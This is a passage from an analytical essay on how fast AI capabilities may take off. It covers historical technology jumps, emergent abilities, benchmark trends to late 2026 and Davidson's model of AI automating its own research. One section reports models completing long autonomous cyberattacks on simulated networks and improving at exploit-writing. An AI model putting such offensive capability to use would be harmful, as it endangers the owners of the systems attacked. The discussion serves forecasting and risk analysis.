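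If general intelligence is like that exit, developers who always keep the most useful system could get stuck, while a project trying something strange might find it. Usefulness would then jump, even though most developers had already been aiming for it. But novelty search works best when there are few places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed an outer wall of the maze, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost most of its advantage. There are vastly more possible designs for a mind than positions in a walled maze, and most of those designs are useless.

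Chollet has accused the AI industry of getting stuck in roughly this way. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports that he said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models drew money and attention away from other approaches. Systems built on language models have since done very well on Chollet's tests, which makes the accusation harder to defend, though it could still be true if a neglected approach would have led to AGI sooner.

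### Generality as a by-product

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argues that developers do not need to aim at general intelligence, because an agent that learns to maximise a simple reward in a rich enough environment will acquire it. A squirrel that wants as many nuts as possible needs to see, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. A robot rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean should also need a wide range of abilities.

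A simple reward may require many abilities, but the argument leaves out that a learner can often score well with a few specialised tricks and then stop improving. Squirrels, for example, have collected nuts for millions of years without evolving general intelligence. Silver and his colleagues do not claim to know how quickly an agent would learn, and their argument does not show whether generality would appear gradually.

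In practice, developers care about breadth. Yudkowsky, who has little sympathy for Christiano's argument, acknowledged in 2021 that people were already trying to optimise for generality with systems such as MuZero and GPT-3. GPT-3 learned to translate, do simple arithmetic and write a little code by predicting text of every kind, without a separate objective for any of these skills. OpenAI chose this training because it hoped for such results. Breadth was a by-product of the training objective, but developers aimed for it when deciding which kind of model to build next.

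If generality arises as a by-product, abilities that developers did not train together should still improve together. Benchmark results show something like this. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in 2024 that a single statistical factor accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between language models on a set of standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a similar factor across a wider range of tests. It also found a second, smaller factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they are good at multi-step tasks but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images.

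A common factor is weaker evidence of general ability in AI than it looks, for a reason that does not apply to mice. If a company improves its models' mathematics and legal work every year, using separate teams and data, the scores across ten years of models will be almost perfectly correlated, even if progress in one subject never helped the other. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on law. The Claude factor and Astra's uneven results both suggest that a developer's choices can make abilities diverge.

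In 2025 two researchers disagreed about whether pretraining can play the role that evolution played for humans. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world against which to check whether they were right. Animals, he argued, learn from the consequences of their actions, and he thinks that if we understood how a squirrel learns, we would have most of what we need to understand human intelligence.

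Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have built a great deal into its brain. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for that process. It gives a model both knowledge and general methods of learning and solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge sometimes hinders the model, and would like to remove much of it while keeping the methods.

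If Karpathy is right, an AI's general ability arises more like ours did than Christiano's contrast suggests, because in both cases a search for something else produced it. An important difference is that any small gain in general understanding should slightly improve the model's predictions straight away, because text covers almost everything people do, whereas early culture may have done nothing for the fitness of the first chimpanzee to try it.

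If Sutton is right, developers have not yet adopted the target that would lead to general intelligence. Switching to it could produce rapid gains, for the reason Christiano gives in the human case. Christiano did not expect this to happen across a whole field of AI projects, but it arguably has happened once. The leading developers had relied mainly on training models to predict text, and around 2024 they began to put much more effort into rewarding correct reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that have had only pretraining still do badly even on the 2019 puzzles, while those trained to reason have nearly mastered them. The companies had always wanted useful products, but for years their main training objective produced little ability to solve such puzzles.

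## Whether progress is smooth on what is aimed at

Christiano's rule applies to more than brains and AI. If he is right, the qualities that people deliberately improve should rise fairly smoothly, and sudden jumps should occur mostly in qualities that nobody was trying to improve. Inventors have worked to increase speed, range and firepower for centuries and left records of their results, so the rule can be tested against the history of technology without guessing about early hominids.

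### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on 37 technological trends (38 by the count in Grace's summary), such as the height of the tallest structure and the warmest temperature at which a material superconducts. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, whichever seemed to fit better, and measured each jump in years of progress at the past rate, as with the chess ratings. Grace called a jump robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

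Ten events brought a robust jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five more brought one of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the extended trend by at least ten years, but those trends were so noisy or sparse that this wasn't remarkable. About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. That is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, since people had suggested many of the trends because they seemed to contain one. On average, large robust jumps made up only 1.4 per cent of new data points but 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

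The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend used to measure it. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

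Grace also separated features, which are good to have but not the main point of an activity, from measures of overall performance. The 16 trends about features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Christiano would expect this, but it isn't a proper test of his rule, because features are also easier to measure, so their jumps are easier to find. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them.

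The Paris Gun is the clearest case of a jump in something nobody was aiming for. The German army used it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, when the previous altitude record for any man-made object was roughly one mile. The army wanted to frighten Parisians and had no interest in altitude. It accepted poor accuracy, a small payload and barrels that wore out quickly in exchange for range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building.

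Other cases fit the rule less well:

| Event | What jumped | Were the builders aiming at it? | What had held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached | No | Little demand for such a gun |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | Yes | Half a cable carries no messages |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | Only partly, since the prize was for crossing at all | Aircraft lacked the range |
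| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Only partly, since range mattered too | Rockets lacked the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with TNT | Yes | Nobody had discovered fission |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | Yes | Theory seemed to rule it out |

The third column is a matter of judgement, but at least three of these jumps happened on a measure that the people involved badly wanted to improve. *AI Impacts* puts the first telegraph cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages, and Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, was trying to improve how such messages were sent. Christiano's rule therefore has exceptions, though it may still describe a tendency.

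In several cases, progress on the measure depended on crossing a threshold in something else. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft speed improved steadily for more than a decade while range grew. The first aircraft to cross without stopping averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day.

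The missile had even less chance of a gradual start, because it flies unpowered for most of its journey and has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the speed of rockets could have forecast this jump. These cases resemble the rows in the two-trait model where usefulness stays at zero until ability passes 1.5.

### Yudkowsky's precedents

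Yudkowsky draws on some of the same history to argue that abrupt change is normal. One of his favourite examples, from his 2008 debate with Hanson, is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each neutron in the pile led to k new neutrons on average, and k rose gradually as the pile grew. While k is below 1, a source that supplies one extra neutron per generation brings the number in the pile to a steady 1/(1 − k), the same formula as for the stock of knowledge in Pope's argument. That is about 1,670 neutrons at k = 0.9994, but at k = 1.0006 the number grows without limit, and in Fermi's pile the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

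The example supports both sides. Fermi's team was aiming at k, which rose smoothly, and by measuring it they could predict when it would pass 1. The energy released depended on k and behaved completely differently after that point. An AI developer would be surprised by a similar change if they tracked only the equivalent of the energy released and not the equivalent of k.

In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argue over the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb. Christiano says that a machine like the Flyer has to get much better before it matters, and that by then an industry has grown up around it and progress has become more predictable. He regards the bomb as close to the limit of how abrupt progress can plausibly be. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the bomb was around 4,500 times as effective as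 TNT. But Christiano says it took a project costing tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. He thinks it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more for nuclear weapons to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

Grace's figures partly support this. She found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though she considers those estimates very uncertain. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of answer. He objects that someone can always find a graph on which the bomb seems to fit the earlier trend, and that people who like smooth graphs can look for industries that have them. He says world output is smooth because it adds up so many things that a leap in one hardly shows.

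They disagree in the same way about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano first measured the trend in stones, the handicap weaker players receive. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. He put AlphaGo's best successor 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend, attributed about three of these to extra computing power, and called the result five or six years ahead of schedule.

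Yudkowsky suspected that measuring in stones made progress look smoother than it was, and said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating based on who beats whom. Christiano redid the calculation using Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the new system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which puts the system 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some years for better hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, and in a later edit settled on about ten.

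A change of scale and a few corrections moved the same program from five years ahead of trend to ten, the threshold for what AI Impacts calls a moderate jump. Chess had much better records and much more investment than Go, and its curve was so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend stood out. Christiano thinks progress in Go jumped because so few people had worked on it, and AlphaGo took far more engineering than any earlier Go program. If this explanation is right, progress on a measure is smooth only if many people have been aiming at it for some time, with enough money to try the good ideas early.

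AI Impacts also considers a different measure, the ability of one system to learn many games. DeepMind may have leapt ahead on this measure, but it is unclear whether anyone else had been trying to improve on it. If nobody had, the leap is weak evidence about how progress goes when many groups are competing.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Gradient descent aims to reduce a model's loss, and the loss falls much as Christiano's rule predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computation. They estimated that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and this held over many orders of magnitude.

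Particular skills can improve much more abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, even though the loss had been falling all along. No one was training these models on arithmetic in particular, so progress seems to have been smooth on the training target but abrupt on its by-products.

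Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed many of the jumps on how researchers had scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored arithmetic by how many characters a model got wrong, the improvement was gradual.

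Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability q^10.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Steps a person would have to repair, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If a task has ten independent steps, improving the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 per cent raises success on the whole task from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who tests only whole tasks will therefore see a leap that does not appear in tests of single steps.

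The word "mirage" goes a little too far, however. The leap is real for a customer who wants the whole task done and so cares about the middle column. The model's usefulness rises more smoothly because, as Ngo noted, people can make up for what it lacks. An engineer who checks the work has two steps to repair at first and later only one every other time, so the model already saves effort at the 80 per cent stage. The leap returns when no one can help, as when an AI agent works alone.

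Some of the leaps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

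Differences between training runs reconcile some of the evidence for smooth progress with some of the evidence for sudden jumps. If 10 per cent of runs learn a skill at one model size, 50 per cent at the next and 90 per cent at a third, average performance rises smoothly. But a company can afford only a few runs at the largest size, so it may see the skill appear suddenly, at a size that depends partly on luck. Zhao and Qin's models were far smaller than commercial ones, so we don't know how often this happens in frontier models.

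### The record to late 2026

The best broad measure of AI progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model of ability C, tested on a benchmark of difficulty D, will score about

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting this formula to all the known scores at once gives a value for every model, even those that took different tests.

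In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. So growth in the index sped up once and has been close to linear since, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1 per cent to over 60.

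An index like this would hide a leap in one skill, because it averages over dozens of tests. It is smooth partly for the same reason Yudkowsky gives for why world output is smooth.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, depending on the data and success rate used.

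The ten-step example helps explain why this curve can rise so steeply. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing one of 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon would grow exponentially if the error rate halved at regular intervals. This calculation doesn't include real models' ability to notice and correct some of their mistakes.

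Progress can speed up without a discontinuity. If the horizon has been doubling every seven months and begins to double every four, it will double three times in the next year, which would have taken 21 months at the old rate. It will then be nine months ahead of the old trend, even if no single model jumped. AI Impacts measures the gain from one advance, so it would not count this as a discontinuity. People also have more time to notice a steeper trend than a jump.

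Still, a sharp change in the rate of progress can be a warning of a discontinuity. Grace noticed relatively sharp changes in 15 of her trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

Both measures are nearing the limit of what they can measure. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is "at least 16 hours", and METR considers longer readings unreliable with its present tasks. It could not have told if a model had jumped to 100 hours. Anthropic has its own version of the capabilities index, which includes many private tests, but says in its report on Mythos Preview that few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model accurately.

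On that version, progress after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one puts the bend. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributes the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from AI. It keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the gains came from one simple idea, as Yudkowsky might expect, or from many small ones.

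### A leap in hacking ability

The most direct test of Christiano's rule in recent AI comes from computer security. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports estimates of the length of security task, measured by the time an expert would need, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two 2026 models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

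Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when it came out in September 2025. If it was on the trend, a doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the best models to about 40 minutes by April. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI can't tell how far above the trend the two models are because its longest task takes 12 hours, and it doesn't know whether their results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

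AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If every step were independent and equally likely to succeed, these results would imply success rates of about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. A gain of about two percentage points on each step could therefore double the number of completed attacks. Some of the leap in hacking may be the ten-step effect, with small gains compounding across steps, though a real attacker also gains nothing from an attack that stops halfway.

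Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored two or three months ahead. Measured in years of past progress, Mythos Preview's jump is tiny compared with the telegraph's, and AI Impacts would not list it. But counting in years understates a jump in a field moving this fast. With the horizon doubling every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead would make it nearly three times as long as expected.

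The leap is also clearer in exploiting software weaknesses than in finding them. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known weakness. Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, so earlier models might have found many of these vulnerabilities with the same budget. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

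Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic itself links them to the level of coding ability that models have reached. OpenAI says it trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special edition for security work, mainly to refuse fewer requests rather than to be more capable. This leaves open how much security training GPT-5.5 itself had received.

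If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case fits Christiano's rule fairly well. Anthropic was aiming at programming, and adding Mythos Preview to AISI's curve for METR's software results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. Hacking ability, the by-product, rose much further above its trend. The mechanism could be the same one that let aircraft overtake ships. A model may contain extensive knowledge of software flaws for years but be of little use for hacking until it is reliable enough to complete a long attack.

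However, METR's tests were also at their ceiling, so they might have missed a leap in programming ability. Hacking is also closely related to programming, and a company that trains a model to find and fix bugs is teaching it much of what hacking requires, even if the company doesn't call this security training. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training for anyone to check.

OpenAI's results when it did aim at security are a further reason for caution. In June it released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it called its strongest model yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team, reports that the model scored 39.5 per cent on a hard test of writing exploits, where the ordinary GPT-5.5 had scored 26.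 The score had risen by half within a couple of months of exploit-writing becoming a target. On another test, which was already nearly saturated, the model gained only four points.

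## How forecasters estimate the speed of takeoff

To estimate how long takeoff will last, a forecaster needs to know how much AI has to improve and how fast it will improve. Human evolution offers one way to guess how much improvement is needed. It is much less useful for estimating the speed, which most forecasters now base on records of AI development.

### Bostrom's ratio and Hanson's growth modes

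In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom writes the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose people contribute a fixed effort H, and an AI of intelligence I adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, cI. With recalcitrance R, the ratio becomes

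dI/dt = (H + cI)/R.

At first the AI contributes little to its own improvement, so progress depends on people. Once the AI contributes most of the effort, the speed of progress depends on how difficult it is to improve the AI further. If that difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If it falls as the AI improves, growth is faster than exponential.

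We can't tell from the formula which of these cases applies. Yudkowsky's claim that hominid brains kept improving without sharply diminishing returns is a kind of estimate of recalcitrance, but only for mutation and selection. An improvement that took selection 20,000 years might take an engineer an afternoon or a whole career, so there is no obvious way to convert an estimate for selection into one for engineering.

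Robin Hanson's approach avoids this problem because it needs no theory of what causes growth. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which some quantity doubled at a roughly constant rate. His figures from 2008 are approximately these:

| Mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Size of the largest brains | 30 million years | |
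| Foraging | Human population | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | World economy | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | World economy | 15 years | 60 times |

If a new mode were 60 to 280 times faster than the present one, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Three speed-ups are very little evidence for such a forecast, and the quantity being measured is not the same throughout. Animal brains appear only in the first row, and removing them would not change the range.

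The modes show how fast growth became, but not how quickly each mode replaced the last. To measure that, Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares successive doublings of world output. Each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 took a third to a half as long as the one before, cutting the doubling time from 1,055 years to 33. Industrial growth therefore arrived through several moderate accelerations over eight centuries. None of the five doublings since 1913 has been twice as fast as the one before.

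If a new mode arrived in the same way, each doubling would take 40 per cent as long as the last. After a doubling that took 15 years, the next five would take 6 years, 2.4 years, one year, five months and two months. The whole change would take about ten years and count as slow by Christiano's test. Davidson expects a slightly more abrupt change, with a couple of doublings that take a third or a quarter as long as the one before. He also puts the chance of a doubling that takes less than an eighth as long at more than 20 per cent.

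### The effective-compute gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the change within a year if they gave it priority. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary, but he thinks AI could reach 5 per cent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and might already have transformed the economy by 50 per cent.

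He measures the distance between the two levels in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute has doubled. The length of takeoff is then roughly

gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year,

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

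Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The full report gives each piece of evidence a weight from 1 to 5. Five of them suggest a size for the gap:

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between fields in how much training AI needs | About 5 | 4 |
| How quickly AI improves within one field | About 5 | 3 |
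| How long a task runs before the AI gets feedback | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | About 3 | 2 |

Davidson also considered how hard AGI will be to train, what current AI can do, and how awkward it is to automate only part of a job. If companies find partial automation too much trouble, AI may do little paid work until it can take over whole jobs, which would narrow the gap.

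In his comparison with animals, Davidson estimates that the human brain has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and allows perhaps another factor of three for better design, for a total of around ten. A network ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training computation, because it learns from ten times as many examples and does ten times as much work on each. But humans and chimpanzees spend about the same length of time learning, so over a lifetime the difference is only a factor of ten. The gap in training computation from chimpanzee to human is therefore one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson raises his estimate to about three orders of magnitude because AI is much better at some tasks than others, and so should begin to do useful work earlier than this comparison suggests.

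For people, Davidson estimates that a brain 10 per cent larger might add 4.5 IQ points. About 24 such increases would make a brain ten times as large and add some 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. With training computation growing as the square of size, this again corresponds to two orders of magnitude more computation. Davidson rightly calls the extrapolation heroic, since no two healthy adults have brains that differ in size by close to a factor of ten. He also notes that a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

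Davidson chose four orders of magnitude by judgement. A weighted average of the five estimates, counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5, is 4.2, so his weights describe that judgement fairly well. Without the comparison with animals the average would be 4.4, and without either brain comparison it would be 5. The comparison among people would still hold even if the evolution analogy failed, because it doesn't depend on why our ancestors pulled ahead.

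Doubts about the chimpanzee comparison would tend to lengthen takeoff in this model. If Pope is right that culture produced most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, a larger brain achieved less than it seems to have, and extra computation should achieve less too. If Christiano is right, selection for usefulness could have made an animal with a chimpanzee's brain, or a smaller one, much more useful. AI would then reach the 20 per cent mark earlier and have further to go. Davidson considers a similar case in which rats selected for the purpose can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. Human brains have about 100 times the computing power of rat brains, or perhaps 1,000 times allowing for better design, and he puts the resulting gap at four to six orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

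### From a gap to a length of time

A worked example shows how much depends on the size of the gap. On the counts given earlier, humans have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If the size of a network corresponds to the number of neurons, and training computation grows with the square of size, the gap is about 9-fold. Suppose the computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and

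- a 9-fold gap takes log 9 / log 15, or about 0.8 years, which is roughly ten months;
- a gap of four orders of magnitude takes log 10,000 / log 15, or about 3.4 years.

At the slower combined rate of 10.7 times a year reported earlier, the answers are about eleven months and 3.9 years.

These times show how long it would take to obtain the effective compute, but not what a model would gain from it. Developers have increased effective compute ninefold several times since GPT-3. The models improved each time, but no improvement resembled the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A ninefold increase may make such a difference somewhere on the scale, but we can't work out where from neuron counts.

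Davidson assumed much slower growth. In his simplest calculation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. When he modelled investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, this rose to about twelve years, and allowing AI to speed up research and the economy cut it to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median was about three years, partly because he excluded combinations of assumptions under which AI should already have been doing far more work than it was in 2023.

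His own median is also three years. He gives takeoff a 10 per cent chance of taking less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 20 years. A wide range is appropriate for a model with so many guesses. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts 16 main parameters and about 50 others. It finds that changing the settings easily moves the date of AGI, but that most settings still produce a sharp acceleration towards the end. The acceleration disappears only if extra researchers hardly help one another, if a few tasks that AI can't do hold up all the rest, or if many settings are made pessimistic at once.

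In the model, if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI becomes useful sooner and has more time to speed up the remaining research. A slow takeoff can therefore end before a fast one that begins late. Christiano had made the same point without a model.

### AI that does AI research

AI can speed up AI research by doing only part of it. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies total output by at least 1/(1 − x). Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³, which applies when AI can do an unlimited amount of its own share. Automating 20 per cent of research would therefore make it 1.25 to 2 times as fast, and automating half would make it 2 to 8 times as fast.

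Full automation could have a much larger effect, because training a model takes far more computation than running one. In an example quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson supposes that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easy improvements have been made and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or four million years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it. If the copies could share the work perfectly, they would need about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

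Such a burst of progress could soon die down if each improvement became harder to find. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, set out the condition for it to continue. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling its efficiency doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress keeps accelerating, but if r is below 1, they get longer.

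If the first doubling takes a month, the results are as follows:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 4 months | 6 months |

Davidson's 2023 estimate of r was about 1.25, based partly on what he calls a shaky estimate of how research spending had grown. A modest error could mean that the true value of r is below 1. The calculation also leaves out time spent waiting for experiments. Copies of an AI may have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on, and some training runs take months however many researchers are available.

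Even a loop that dies down could bring a lot of progress first. In the table, five doublings take ten months when r is 0.7. Human researchers would take five years, at Davidson's rough figure of one doubling a year. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a more detailed calculation on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. In that calculation, with r at 0.7 and no new computers, the first year after full automation would still bring 3.5 years of progress.

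The condition on r resembles the one for Fermi's reactor, which became critical when k passed 1. Yudkowsky uses that comparison to argue that a threshold can arrive with little useful warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepts that there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, but says it came only an hour earlier and that earlier nuclear systems had produced hardly any net power. He imagines an AI company that has been using a model on a dozen experiments to help build smaller AIs, and then sets the next version to work on improving itself.

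Christiano replies that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is excellent at it. He expects the mediocre systems to speed up research gradually while people still do most of the work. He thinks improvements may become self-reinforcing long before takeoff, and that the acceleration will at first be slow by human standards.

The table supports Christiano on this point. If r is 1.25 but the first doubling takes two years, ten doublings take nearly twelve years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires short early doublings as well as an r above the threshold, and early doublings are short only if AI can already do a great deal of research. Yudkowsky's scenario is still possible if a company goes from slight automation to nearly complete automation in one step, for example because a new design suddenly works. This returns to the old question of whether intelligence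 can jump suddenly.

### Signs of feedback in 2026

The loop has been easier to study since companies began to publish figures on how much their own models contribute to research. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is a short account by two of the nine economists behind a paper of the same name. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from an AI's abilities to further improvement, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. The first kind clearly exists, so an announcement that self-improvement has begun may mean very little.

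The two economists discuss why an acceleration might not last. Data, computing power or experiments might run short, or AI might turn out to be good at improving algorithms and little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable AI model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They have estimated values for their own model, but call the result very loose and a first draft.

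Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. It did not report a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. If leading work meant fully automating it, Davidson's formula would imply a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5 times. People still supervised the work, so a figure near or below the bottom of that range is more likely, which is consistent with the absence of a doubling.

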